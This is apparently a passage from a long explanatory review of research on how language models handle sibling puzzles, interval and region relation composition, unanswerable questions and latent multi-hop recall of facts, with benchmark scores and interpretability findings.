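Most models answered these questions correctly almost every time, including some that had always failed the original question. They could evidently add the numbers and recognise that Alice was a girl. The question about the total number of girls even has the same answer as the original. Models had difficulty when they had to consider the family from the brother's position and include Alice among his sisters.

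Results varied greatly between versions. GPT-4 was almost always wrong when Alice had four sisters and one brother, and almost always right when she had one sister and four brothers. Nezhurina and colleagues attribute these swings to the numbers alone, but the first version also mentions the sisters first, while the second mentions the brothers first. Word order can't explain everything, though. When the prompt also stated that Alice was female, GPT-4o did very well with two sisters and much worse with four, even though both versions mention the sisters first.

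### Is the Alice question a fair test?

The question is arguably ambiguous, because Alice's brother could have half-sisters. Another version avoids this by replacing siblings with friends. Everyone mentioned is friends with everyone else and has no other friends, and the model must work out how many female friends one of Alice's male friends has. The answer is again M + 1. Accuracy was still low or varied sharply with the numbers used, so ambiguity about parents is not the main explanation.

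A stronger objection is that the result may not generalise. The paper describes a "complete reasoning breakdown", but it tested four versions of one puzzle, which the researchers acknowledge is a small sample. They also found that correct answers from the better models usually came with correct reasoning. Large swings in accuracy are also not typical of every simple word problem. On GSM-Symbolic, a test that varies the details of school arithmetic problems, GPT-4o's accuracy varied by only 7 percentage points, compared with 67 on the Alice question. The researchers suspect the variation was smaller because models had seen many similar arithmetic problems in training.

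The puzzle also became famous, which makes later scores on it less informative. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released after the first version of the paper, answered three of the four versions correctly every time. It did much worse on a variant in which Alice and Bob are siblings, Alice has three sisters and Bob has six brothers. The question is how many brothers Alice has, and the answer is seven, because Bob counts too. The researchers produced the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B by training it on the original puzzle, so Claude may have learned this particular question.

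The first reasoning models did better but were not fully reliable. OpenAI's o1-preview solved the original puzzle, its Alice and Bob variant and a harder puzzle about cousins almost every time, but on a puzzle about two overlapping groups of colleagues, its accuracy ranged from below 60% to above 80% as one number changed. On the same puzzle, o3-mini's accuracy ranged from above 90% to below 10%. DeepSeek-R1 ranged from nearly 100% to 20% on the friends version.

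Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of how the models of late 2026 perform. Pashby's high scores on short family problems are more recent, but those problems only require a model to name a relation, not to count relatives or decide whether to include the person it started from.

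## What happens when the facts leave more than one answer open?

Facts can leave a question open in two ways. Sometimes the prompt doesn't contain enough information to answer it, as with the 2024 prompts about whether Alice is younger than Tim and whether Aig has grandchildren. In other cases each chain of facts allows several answers, but only one answer fits all the chains. Models have had trouble with both. In 2025 OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini answered 90% of questions about regions correctly when following one chain of nine facts, but only 48% when combining two such chains. Newer models are almost perfect at listing what a single pair of facts allows, but studies up to September 2026 found that many reasoning models still try to answer unanswerable questions.

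### Two chains, one answer

The 13 relations between stretches of time come from a 1983 paper by the computer scientist James Allen. *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* explains that Allen wanted to represent events in stories and plans, which rarely give exact dates.

Suppose a festival took place before a march, and the march took place during a strike. The festival must have ended before the strike did, but it may have ended before the strike began or taken place entirely within it. The festival could still have any of five relations to the strike: "before", "meets", "overlaps", "starts" or "during".

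We then learn that the festival contained a conference (W) and that the conference overlapped the strike, meaning the conference began before the strike and ended during it. So the festival was already under way when the strike started. It could have ended before the strike did, at the same time or later, so this chain leaves three possible relations.

| Chain | What follows | Relations left between X and Z |
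|---|---|---|
| X before V, V during Z | X ended before Z ended | before, meets, overlaps, starts, during |
| X contains W, W overlaps Z | X began before Z and ended after Z began | overlaps, contains, finished by |

Only "overlaps" is in both sets, so it is the answer. A solver that picked the most likely relation from the first chain and stopped there could easily get this wrong.

In a longer chain, the solver has to carry a whole set of possible relations from one step to the next. Suppose the strike "meets" an election campaign, meaning that it ended exactly as the campaign began. We would look up the result of composing each of the first chain's five relations with "meets", then merge the results. All five give "before", so the festival was certainly over before the campaign began. The set of possibilities can therefore shrink as well as grow as a chain gets longer.

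### Regions that touch, overlap or contain one another

The same method works for areas on a map. RCC-8, short for Region Connection Calculus, has eight relations, and exactly one of them holds between any two regions:

- DC (disconnected): the regions are completely separate.
- EC (externally connected): they touch only at the edge.
- PO (partially overlapping): they share some area, but neither is part of the other.
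- TPP (tangential proper part): the first lies inside the second and touches its edge.
- NTPP (non-tangential proper part): the first lies inside the second without touching its edge.
- TPPi and NTPPi: the converses of the last two, with the second region inside the first.
- EQ (equal): the regions coincide.

For example, if a park borders a village (EC) and the village partly overlaps a flood zone (PO), the composition table allows five relations between the park and the flood zone: DC, EC, PO, TPP and NTPP. The park could be separate from the flood zone or entirely inside it. But it can't contain or equal the flood zone, because part of the flood zone lies in the village, and the park and the village don't overlap.

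### How did models do with several chains?

*Large Language and Reasoning Models are Shallow Disjunctive Reasoners* (Khalid, Nourollah and Schockaert, 2025) tests models on such problems using a benchmark called STaR. Each problem gives a network of facts about how regions or intervals relate, and the model must name the relation between two of those regions or intervals. Every problem has exactly one right answer. Each problem links the two items by b chains, each of length k.

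The prompt included the full composition table, so a model didn't need to have memorized it. Facts and answers were written as numbers, with DC as 1, EC as 2, PO as 4 and so on, which made the prompts compact but not much like ordinary language.

The table gives o3-mini's accuracy. Random guessing would score 0.125 on regions and about 0.077 on intervals.

| Chains (b) | Facts per chain (k) | Regions | Intervals |
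|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 9 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 9 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.44 | 0.36 |

Each score comes from 50 problems, so a score near 0.5 could be off by about 14 points either way. The drop from one chain to two is still too large to be chance.

The amount of reading does not explain the lower scores either. Two chains of five contain at most ten facts, about as many as one chain of nine, yet o3-mini scored 22 points lower on the two chains for both regions and intervals. If it had followed each chain with the same reliability, a success rate of 0.90 on one chain of nine would predict 0.81 on two and 0.73 on three.

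That prediction is probably too optimistic, because a single chain must lead to one relation for the problem to have a unique answer, whereas each of several chains can leave a set of possible relations. The lower scores therefore reflect two difficulties, keeping track of larger sets and finding the relations they share, and the experiment can't separate their effects. Khalid and colleagues did find that o3-mini's accuracy fell roughly in line with the number of set intersections a problem required.

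Models without long reasoning did much worse. Unless they had extra training, they scored close to chance on all but the simplest problems, which had at most two chains of up to four facts. Two small Qwen models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output did little better. The paper describes both as below chance whenever there was more than one chain, but it reports a score of 0.26 for the larger one on region problems with two chains of nine facts, about twice the chance rate.

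An ordinary algorithm can solve these problems quickly by repeating three operations: composing relations, merging the results into a set, and intersecting sets that describe the same pair. Networks designed for this kind of task had already scored almost perfectly on STaR, even though they had to learn the composition table from examples.

### A shortcut through "equals"

Khalid and colleagues also trained several open models on tens of thousands of STaR problems with chains of two to four facts, then tested them on longer chains. The trained models did much better than before, and about equally well whether a problem had two, three or four chains. This was suspicious, since more chains should make a problem harder.

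The models had learned a shortcut. Suppose that in one chain A equals B, B is inside C, and C equals D. Then A is inside D, and the other chains don't need to be checked. Any chain made up of "equals" and at most one other relation gives the answer on its own. The inference is valid, but it only works on problems that contain such a chain.

The results for individual relations show how much the models relied on it. On region problems with two chains of nine, the trained Qwen2.5-14B found every case of EQ, TPPi and NTPPi, but none of the 17 cases of NTPP. NTPPi is the inverse of NTPP, so a model that applied the table consistently should have done about equally well on both.

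o3-mini had a different profile. It got some problems right for almost every relation but was not perfect on any, and it found only half the cases of EQ. This looks more like a model that was applying the table and making mistakes. It did better on problems with a shortcut chain too, as did the small Qwen reasoning models, though none of them had been trained on STaR.

The reasoning models missed shortcuts partly because they missed whole chains. Khalid and colleagues measured the share of chains between the two items that appeared in the small Qwen models' written reasoning on interval problems, and found that it declined roughly exponentially. The 7-billion-parameter model also wrote less when there were more chains. The researchers suggest that it gave up sooner because it was aware of its limitations, but it may simply have missed the remaining chains. OpenAI doesn't show o3-mini's full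 reasoning, but the summaries the researchers read followed a similar pattern.

So part of the difficulty is search, as it was for o4-mini on DecompSR's shuffled stories. A model has to find both chains before it can intersect the two sets.

Sometimes the deciding fact isn't on any path between the two people or things in the question. *When No Paths Lead to Rome* (2025) gives an example in which we can work out that Ann is Todd's maternal aunt only by considering Wes, who isn't on any path from Ann to Todd. Even leading neural networks built for relational reasoning struggled with such problems.

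### Can newer models list the possibilities?

Nobody appears to have published STaR scores for models from 2026. The closest evidence is QSTRBench, in which Cohn and Blackwell asked models for single entries of composition tables, including all 169 for intervals and all 64 for RCC-8.

The best models made almost no mistakes on composition questions. Across three runs, GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort got one of 507 interval compositions wrong, and GPT-5 got one of 192 RCC-8 compositions wrong. Most of their other errors were on a different task, which asked how a relation could change if the regions or intervals moved or changed shape.

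This is a big improvement in a short time. Cohn and Blackwell's earlier study, *Can Large Language Models Reason about the Region Connection Calculus?* (2024), asked six models for the 49 RCC-8 compositions that don't involve EQ, 30 times each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, but only 35% of its answers were completely correct, compared with 3% for GPT-3.5. Claude named TPP 574 times and its converse TPPi only 404 times, although the two appear equally often in the correct table. When invented words replaced the names of the relations, Claude's average score, which included partial credit, fell from 0.69 to 0.58.

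Such a drop suggests that the models were partly relying on RCC-8 material from their training data. In QSTRBench, o1 still scored 0.81 on RCC-8 when the prompt gave no definitions, so it had clearly retained a good deal from training. It scored 0.80 when the researchers swapped the names, for example using the label for "equal" to mean "touching", so it could also follow definitions that conflicted with what it had learned. It did worst, at 0.53, with invented names and small diagrams made of text characters.

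Weaker models tended to name too few possibilities. Across the nine sets of relations in QSTRBench, GPT-4o named 22% of the relations that the facts allowed, compared with 66% for DeepSeek-R1 and 98% for GPT-5.2 at high effort. Two sets, with 22 and 25 relations, supply about 70% of the composition questions, so these figures mainly reflect performance on unusually complicated sets. Still, 28 of the 33 runs left out more relations than they wrongly added.

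To solve a STaR problem, a model must not only know every entry but also find the chains, carry sets along them and intersect the results. The interval networks that Zhou and colleagues used in July 2026 are a better guide to performance on STaR, because their facts can link two events by many routes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 97% accurate on these networks, so strong models of 2026 would probably beat o3-mini's scores on STaR, though Zhou and colleagues asked yes-or-no questions and didn't control the number of chains.

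Problems that need several chains may also be uncommon in everyday text. In the narratives in *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, an average of 88.7% of event pairs had a relation that could be derived by combining two other known relations, with only one possible result.

### When the facts never settle the question

QSTRBench tells models to expect more than one possibility. Most users don't give that warning, so a model also has to detect unanswerable questions without being told.

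*WorldSense* (Benchekroun, Dervishi and colleagues, 2023), one of the first large tests of this, used prompts much like the one about Alice and Tim. The prompts described three to five people or objects ordered by position, time or size. In one example, a ball is to the left of a mug, and a chair is to the right of the ball. The model must choose whether the chair is to the right of the mug, to the left of it, or whether "it is impossible to decide". The last option is correct, because we know only that the mug and the chair are both to the right of the ball.

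GPT-4 was strongly biased toward definite answers when the facts left more than one answer open, even though the prompt allowed an indefinite one. Across the whole benchmark, which also included ordinary inferences and contradictory descriptions, it scored 76%, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored about 56%. Asking GPT-4 to plan and reason step by step raised its score by less than five points.

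After training on up to a million examples, Llama 2 reached 77%. The improvement carried over to new objects, new subjects and longer lists, but not to relations that don't put things in a linear order, such as whether two lines are parallel.

### Does training a model to reason help?

Most studies have found that reasoning models are worse than other models at recognizing when the facts leave more than one answer open, even though they have more time to detect that something is missing.

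In *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2025) removed one number from each of 582 school arithmetic problems and checked that the problems could no longer be solved. The table shows how often each model pointed out the missing number and either declined to answer or asked for it, along with the average length of the replies in tokens.

| Model | Reasoning model? | Pointed out the gap | Length, number missing | Length, complete problem |
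|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | yes | 56% | 838 | 348 |
| Gemini 1.5 | no | 55% | 103 | 156 |
| GPT-4o | no | 47% | 202 | 212 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | no | 44% | 219 | 246 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | yes | 25% | 2,302 | 519 |
| o3-mini | yes | 24% | 1,516 | 384 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | yes | 17% | 3,246 | 1,226 |
| s1.1-32B | yes | 16% | 5,024 | 1,896 |

The three 32-billion-parameter models are the most useful comparison because all are versions of Qwen2.5. The two trained to reason wrote far more than the third and pointed out the gap much less often. o1 was an exception, with the highest score in the table. It had also often declined to answer on DecompSR.

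Some apparent failures may have been reasonable replies. A model could have noticed that a number was missing, assumed a plausible one and stated the assumption. A user might have found that reply helpful even though the model did not decline to answer.

Models did much better when the gap was obvious. When Fan and colleagues paired a story about cookies with a question about pencils, DeepSeek-R1 objected 84% of the time and GPT-4o 96%. The gap is harder to notice in the 2024 prompts about Alice and Aig, because everyone in the question also appears in the facts.

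*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern across a wider range of questions. It combines 20 datasets, including WorldSense, that together contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. One example asks how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, without giving the dog's weight. Two models trained to reason were on average 24% worse at recognising such questions than the models they were built from. Larger models were hardly any better than smaller ones.

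Raising the limit on s1.1's reasoning from 512 to 4,096 tokens helped it solve more of the answerable problems, but didn't make it better at recognising unanswerable ones, and made it worse on one dataset. Raising o1's reasoning effort gave mixed results.

The models often seem to have detected that the facts were insufficient but answered anyway. Their reasoning contained more expressions of doubt than their final replies, and *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem can be solved but don't state it. The main difficulty may therefore be reporting that the facts are insufficient rather than detecting it.

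Training rewards are a plausible cause. Developers commonly train reasoning models on problems with a known answer and reward them for getting it right. If every training problem has an answer, a model is never rewarded for saying that there isn't one. Kirichenko and colleagues compared Tülu models released at successive stages of training and found that the stage using these rewards made the models worse at recognising unanswerable questions.

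Changing the rewards helps, as it should if rewards are the cause. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) found that small reasoning models usually identified the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning but kept reasoning anyway. They trained four models on a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions, penalizing them for continuing past that point. Recognition of unanswerable questions improved by 14.7% on average, the reasoning became 44% shorter, and the models could still answer ordinary questions. A simpler remedy also works to some extent. Kirichenko and colleagues got better results by adding instructions that described when a model shouldn't answer.

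The harm is well established for open models with up to about 70 billion parameters, but less clear for the leading commercial ones. In one test, o1 did well but o3-mini did badly. These studies didn't include the strongest models of 2026.

### How do people cope with open questions?

People find open descriptions difficult too. In a 1989 experiment, the psychologists Ruth Byrne and Philip Johnson-Laird read people short descriptions of how objects were laid out and asked how two of the objects were related. People did worse when a description fitted more than one layout, even if the answer was the same in every layout. They did worst when the layouts gave different answers, so that nothing definite followed.

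Byrne and Johnson-Laird propose that people imagine a layout and read the answer off it. When a description fits two layouts, people need to imagine both, but many stop at the first. Stopping there would produce much the same error as GPT-4's bias toward definite answers on WorldSense, though the underlying process could be quite different.

People also tend to imagine the same layout first. In a 2007 experiment that Cohn and Blackwell describe, 20 German speakers and 20 Mongolian speakers considered pairs of RCC-8 facts that allowed several relations. Between 30% and 87.5% chose the most popular relation, compared with 12.5% expected by chance, and both groups preferred "disconnected" whenever it was possible. Cohn and Blackwell gave language models the same 37 questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed with the most popular human choice on 21 and chose an impossible relation on two. GPT-3.5 chose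 an impossible relation on 17.

Tsvilodub and colleagues compared people and models on arithmetic and common-sense questions, some of which lacked the information needed to answer them. People recognised unanswerable questions well above chance, though less reliably than answerable ones, and spent about the same time on both. Every reasoning model tested did worse than people.

The comparison favours people in two ways. They saw examples of both kinds of question, then had to choose between "Answerable" and "Not definitively answerable". The models wrote free replies, although their prompt included a warning that information might be missing. The researchers also excluded 43 of the 126 participants for failing an attention check. A fairer test would give the models the same two options and include some short spatial and family prompts like those of 2024.

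## Can models chain remembered facts without writing out the steps?

Models can sometimes chain remembered facts through what researchers call latent reasoning, which happens inside the network without written steps, but they do so much less reliably than when the facts are in the prompt. In January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions from memory this way. GPT-4 answered 9.7% and 3.9%, respectively.

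### Two lookups in a single pass

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, use the example "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". The singer is Stevie Wonder, whose mother was Lula. Stevie Wonder is the bridge entity, the unstated item that links the two facts.

If the prompt stated both facts, the model could use attention to fetch them from the text. Here it has to recall who sang the song, then use that name to recall the singer's mother, all in one pass through its layers. If it recalls the singer's name only in an upper layer, few layers remain for the second lookup, and those layers may not hold the fact. Chain of thought avoids this problem because the model writes out the name, then starts the second lookup from the bottom layer.

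### Measuring the compositionality gap

The compositionality gap is the share of questions a model gets wrong among those for which it answers every single-hop part correctly. The other questions are excluded because a model that doesn't know who sang "Superstition" will probably get the question about the singer's mother wrong, whether or not it can combine facts.

*Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3 8B on questions with two to four hops. In 1,029 two-hop cases, the model answered both parts correctly, but it missed the full question in 420 of them, a gap of 41%. This gap excludes 301 cases in which the model missed the full question and at least one of its parts.

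The same calculation gives these gaps for the two models in the study:

| Model | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | 56% | 73% | 81% |
| Llama 3 8B | 41% | 59% | 59% |

Some of this may be unstable knowledge rather than failed composition, as it was in the two-gate test of historical dates.

Ofir Press and colleagues documented the gap in 2022 by asking GPT-3 models about celebrities and encyclopedic facts. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) found that it persists in newer models. On four tasks, the gap for Llama 3 models fell from 72% at one billion parameters to 39% at 405 billion. It was 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for the reasoning model o4-mini, which could use up to 2,000 tokens of reasoning.

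Those figures may overstate the difficulty of composition. The main prompts gave ten examples with answers but no instructions. In one task, a model was given pairs such as 922 and 2044 and had to infer that the rule was to add 100 and then double the result. It might be able to do both steps and still fail to infer the rule.

### Where does the bridge entity appear?

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, looked inside six open models as they completed sentences such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The performer is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. The researchers first removed questions that a model could still answer when part of the chain was missing, as in "The spouse of Imagine is".

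They then copied the model's internal numbers from one position and layer into a second prompt, which invited the model to describe whatever the numbers represented. If it described John Lennon, the bridge entity was already present at that point. The results suggest a pathway with three stages:

1. In the early layers, the model identifies John Lennon at the position of the word "Imagine".
2. In the middle layers, attention carries information about Lennon to the last word of the prompt.
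3. In later layers, the model finds Yoko Ono at that last position.

When Llama 2 13B, which has 40 layers, answered correctly, the bridge entity first appeared at layer 7.7 on average and the final answer at layer 16.9.

Biran and colleagues suspected that models fail on some questions because the first lookup finishes too late. To test this, they copied the numbers from a later layer into an earlier layer at the same position and let the model continue. This "back-patching" gives the model a second chance to use its earlier layers. The table shows the average layer where the bridge entity first appeared and the share of failures that back-patching at the last word could correct. In all these failures, the model had answered both single-hop questions correctly.

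| Model | Layers | Bridge layer, correct answers | Bridge layer, wrong answers | Failures corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 42% |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.2 | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 62% |

Back-patching corrected between 32% and 66% of failures across the two positions tested, which is good evidence that the models often had the knowledge they needed. But a failure counted as corrected if any pair of layers produced the right answer, and a 32-layer model has hundreds of pairs. The bridge entity appeared clearly later in wrong answers for three models but slightly earlier for two, so the evidence on lateness is also mixed.

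The second hop seems to be the weaker one. In their study of Llama 2, Yang and colleagues changed "the singer of 'Thriller'" to "the singer of 'Superstition'", and the model's internal signal for Stevie Wonder grew stronger in about 70% of such comparisons. When they boosted that signal, the model's answer moved closer to the one it gave for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is" in about 60% of cases, where chance would give 50%. The first figure rose with model size, but the second hardly changed between 7 and 70 billion parameters.

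Both tests succeeded together about 40% of the time. Given their individual success rates, this would have happened 42% of the time if they were independent, so on average success at the first hop did not seem to make success at the second more likely. Results varied widely by question type, though, and for up to 23% of types, both tests succeeded in more than 80% of cases.

### Do models always work through the hops in order?

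Models seem to reach some correct answers without passing through the bridge entity. When Llama 3 3B translated a word's opposite into Spanish, Khandelwal and Pavlick saw the English opposite appear first, but they found no sign of the director's name when the model gave the birth year of a film's director. The model was only slightly more accurate on tasks where they could detect the intermediate item.

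They found that the direct route was more common when a single fixed shift in the model's representation space led from the inputs to the answers. However, a director's name could be present in a form that the method can't detect.

Liu and colleagues challenge a fixed order more directly. On four-hop questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly, the final answer first appeared at layer 4.2 on average, and the first bridge entity at layer 5.6. If the model had worked through the hops one by one, the answer should have appeared last.

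They propose that the early layers recall many related facts at once, including some from later in the chain, and that attention in deeper layers selects the answer. If so, a model can fail a question because its early layers recall too little about the later steps, or because its deeper layers don't select the right item.

This doesn't overturn the two-hop pathway, because Liu and colleagues found no such inversion on two-hop questions, where the bridge entity appeared at layer 4.6 and the answer at layer 10.1. The early answer may also be more a guess than a conclusion. Disrupting the early layers at the end of the question affected GPT-J much more than the stronger Llama 3, and the researchers suggest that models rely on this early signal when they take shortcuts.

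### Shortcuts that look like reasoning

Suppose we ask a model which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, and it answers "the United States". It may have recalled that she was born in 1984 and then that Los Angeles hosted the Games that year. But it could also have guessed the answer without those steps, because Johansson is American, so her name and "United States" often occur together in training text, and the United States is a good guess for any question about a host country.

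Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, built a test called SOCRATES to rule out both explanations. They took these steps:

- They kept only questions whose subject and answer never appeared together in any of about 4.8 billion documents.
- They dropped correct answers that the model also gave when the question left out the subject, as in "In the year the person was born".
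- They excluded replies that mentioned the intermediate answer.

Most commercial models' training data is secret, so the documents came from six public collections. The researchers also checked with web searches.

The filtering left 7,232 of roughly 100,000 questions. Among those where the model knew both single facts, GPT-4o answered 7.6% correctly without written steps and 92.8% with chain of thought. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best score without written steps, 8.4%.

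Accuracy varied widely with the type of bridge entity. GPT-4o was right 84.5% of the time when the bridge was a country, as in a question about the national anthem of the country where a university is located, but only 5.7% of the time when the bridge was a year. About 96% of the questions have a year as the bridge, so the overall score mostly reflects performance on those questions. Yang and colleagues suggest that models do better with countries because training text more often presents facts about countries together.

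Shortcuts can inflate scores. Models scored about three times as high on a similar set of questions without the safeguards. Yang and colleagues also checked the celebrity questions that Press and colleagues had used. For 85% of them, the subject and answer appeared together in at least one document of a single public collection. Correct answers to those questions are therefore weak evidence of reasoning, although the overlap does not prove that the models used the association.

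There is some direct evidence that latent reasoning can develop during ordinary training. The training text of the small model OLMo 7B is public, so researchers could confirm that the subject and answer of each question never appeared together in it. At some point in its training, OLMo answered 13 of 110 suitable questions correctly, and for 12 of them it had learned both single facts first.

### Teaching a model new facts

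Another way to rule out shortcuts is to invent the facts. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) trained four existing models on facts about fictional people, for example that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings. For 450 such pairs of facts, the training data also included the two-hop question and its answer, so the models could learn what the task required.

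The researchers then asked two-hop questions about 243 other pairs. The models had learned the single facts and could usually combine them with chain of thought. Without it, all four, including GPT-4o, did no better than chance.

The order in which the layers stored the facts didn't seem to be the main cause of the models' failure to combine them. If the models stored facts in random layers, the first fact would be in a lower layer than the second about half the time, so accuracy should have been around 50%. Balesni and colleagues also forced Llama 3 8B to store the first facts in its lower layers and the second facts higher up, but it still couldn't combine them. Training it to internally represent the bridge entity, which links the two facts, didn't help either.

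The models succeeded in three easier situations. Llama 3 8B could answer some questions when both facts had appeared in the same training document, or when both were in the prompt among ten unrelated pairs. It could also combine an invented fact with a real one from its earlier training. For instance, after being trained on the fact that a fictional woman's favourite programming language was Scala, it could sometimes name the creator of "her favourite programming language".

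Across 17 sets of invented facts, the model recalled more than 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the existing ones, but it answered only about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly. If recall of the two facts behind each question was independent, the model could recall both for about 64% of the questions, so it combined them roughly a third of the time. The model could have guessed the answer to one of the printed examples, in which a woman with the Finnish surname Hassan-Virtanen has a Finnish birthplace, but a surname would not help it guess answers about programming languages.

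When both facts appeared in one training document, Balesni and colleagues always put them in logical order to avoid the reversal curse, in which a model that has learned a fact in one direction tends to fail when asked for it in the other. A model trained on "Russ is married to Hay" may correctly name Russ's wife but not Hay's husband. Lukas Berglund and colleagues demonstrated the effect in models trained on invented facts, and other researchers have found it in models trained on ordinary text.

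The reversal curse is a failure to infer the converse of a remembered fact, so it can occur with a single hop. It can also break a chain if the model learned one of the facts in the wrong direction for the question. It does not explain the reversed directions in the answers to the 2024 prompts, because those prompts stated the facts.

### How well do newer models do?

The January 2026 measurements used questions that link facts people rarely mention together. Most require finding a number and using it to look up another fact. "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" takes two hops, from Tesla to 86 to radon. Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered a three-hop question asking for the state flower of the Nth US state to join the union, where N is Pushkin's age at death. Pushkin died at 37, the 37th state was Nebraska, and its flower is the goldenrod.

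A model that always gave the most common answer would score below 5%. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single-hop parts correctly, and 96.8% of the full questions when it could reason in writing. Missing knowledge or faulty questions can therefore explain only a few of the errors.

The models had to answer immediately, but the prompt could include filler text, such as the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. The filler gives a model more positions at which to compute before it answers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

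| Model | 2 hops, no filler | 2 hops, filler | 3 hops, no filler | 3 hops, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46 | 60 | 18 | 34 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17 | 31 | 5 | 7 |

In the 2022 work on chain of thought, printing a row of dots before the answer made little difference. Here, filler nearly doubled some scores, and repeating the question several times worked about as well. Opus 4.5 scored lower than Opus 4, so newer models were not always better.

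A three-hop chain needs two compositions. If each succeeded 60% of the time, Gemini would answer 36% of three-hop questions correctly, close to its actual 34%. The same calculation predicts 22% for four hops, but every model scored at or near chance. Accumulated errors therefore explain the drop from two hops to three but not the further drop at four, which would fit a model running out of layers.

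Models combine remembered facts more easily when neither lookup depends on the other. Opus 4.5 correctly added uranium's atomic number to Euler's age at death in all 128 attempts. It failed all 128 times when asked to name the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. The second question adds a lookup that can't start until the model has computed the sum. On larger sets of similar questions, Opus 4.5 scored 86% on sums and 7% on elements, while Gemini scored 89% and 36%.

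Gemini's scores may be inflated because its reasoning could not be switched off. The tests supplied the start of its reply, counted any response that included reasoning as wrong, and limited replies to 20 tokens. Gemini may still have used hidden reasoning, but the published estimate of the chance that this greatly inflated its scores is a bit under 10%. Its failure on four-hop questions is also evidence against hidden reasoning, since a model that could write out its steps should have solved many of them.

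Opus 4.5 did far better when the facts were in the prompt. One version had a table for each hop, such as a list of winners of the Nobel Prize in Physics by year. When the prompt repeated the question and tables, the model answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly and more than 75% of four-hop questions, still without writing any steps. It only had to match identical words from one table to the next, which is simpler than working out directions or family relations. Even so, the result shows that it could follow several hops internally, and its main difficulty was doing so from memory.

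These scores are almost a year old. Given how far Gemini 3 Pro was ahead of GPT-4, models released since then may well do better.

### Why is knowing both facts not enough?

Three studies from 2026 trained small models from scratch, which let the researchers control which facts appeared together. All three found that how a fact appears in training affects whether the model can later use it in a chain.

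In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) invented 100,000 people, each with a birthday, an employer and other details, plus one friend and one enemy. A model trained only on the separate facts recalled 97% of them but correctly answered only about 1% of questions such as "When was Y's closest friend born?"

The researchers then added two-hop statements about some of the people. With the best mix of formats, the model correctly answered 76% of new two-hop questions about these people. It never got more than 2% right for everyone else. Statements that left the friend unnamed, as the test questions did, helped on their own, but statements that named the friend did not. The model may partly have been recalling these statements rather than combining facts. Karmim and colleagues conclude that it probably learned associations about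 particular people instead of a general skill.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, examined the two hops separately. They trained an eight-layer model on 40,000 made-up facts and on two-hop questions that used 95% of them. The other 5% appeared in training only as individual facts. The table shows the model's results on new two-hop questions. The last column is for a "looped" version, which passes its result through the same layers a second time.

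| First fact used in training chains? | Second fact used in training chains? | Ordinary model | Looped model |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | perfect | 100% |
| no | yes | improved late in training | 97% |
| yes | no | near chance | 97% |
| no | no | near chance | 84% |

Only the second fact had to appear in chained questions during training. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to what the upper layers learn. When a model learns "Hay was born in Showing" as a separate fact, the name "Hay" is in the text, so the lower layers look up the city and the upper layers only pass it on as the answer. When the question is where Russ's wife was born, the model doesn't recall the name Hay until the middle layers. The upper layers then have to look up the city, which they were never trained to do for that fact. Looping helps because it sends the recalled name back through the lower layers, which have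 learned to look up the city.

This explanation fits Balesni and colleagues' results well. Their model could combine a new first fact with an old second fact, which had probably appeared in many contexts in its original training data, but it failed when both facts were new. The explanation may also account for why storing the second fact in higher layers didn't help, since those layers had still learned it from a written name. Karmim and colleagues could not test the difference because friends and enemies always belonged to the same group, so either both facts were practised or neither was.

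A model can get the missing practice without seeing every fact in a complete two-hop example. In a similar set-up, Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, showed the model each single fact a second time, with a meaningless placeholder that shifted it to the position where the second hop occurs in a chain. The model then learned to combine even facts that had never appeared in a training chain, with no change to its architecture.

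The method worked only when the practised facts also appeared in the new format and training still included two-hop examples built from them. The made-up facts always had the same form, so the researchers knew exactly where the second hop would be. Its position varies in ordinary sentences, and Venuto and Venuto expect larger models trained on natural text would need a different format.

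## How do these failures compare with compositional generalisation in transformers?

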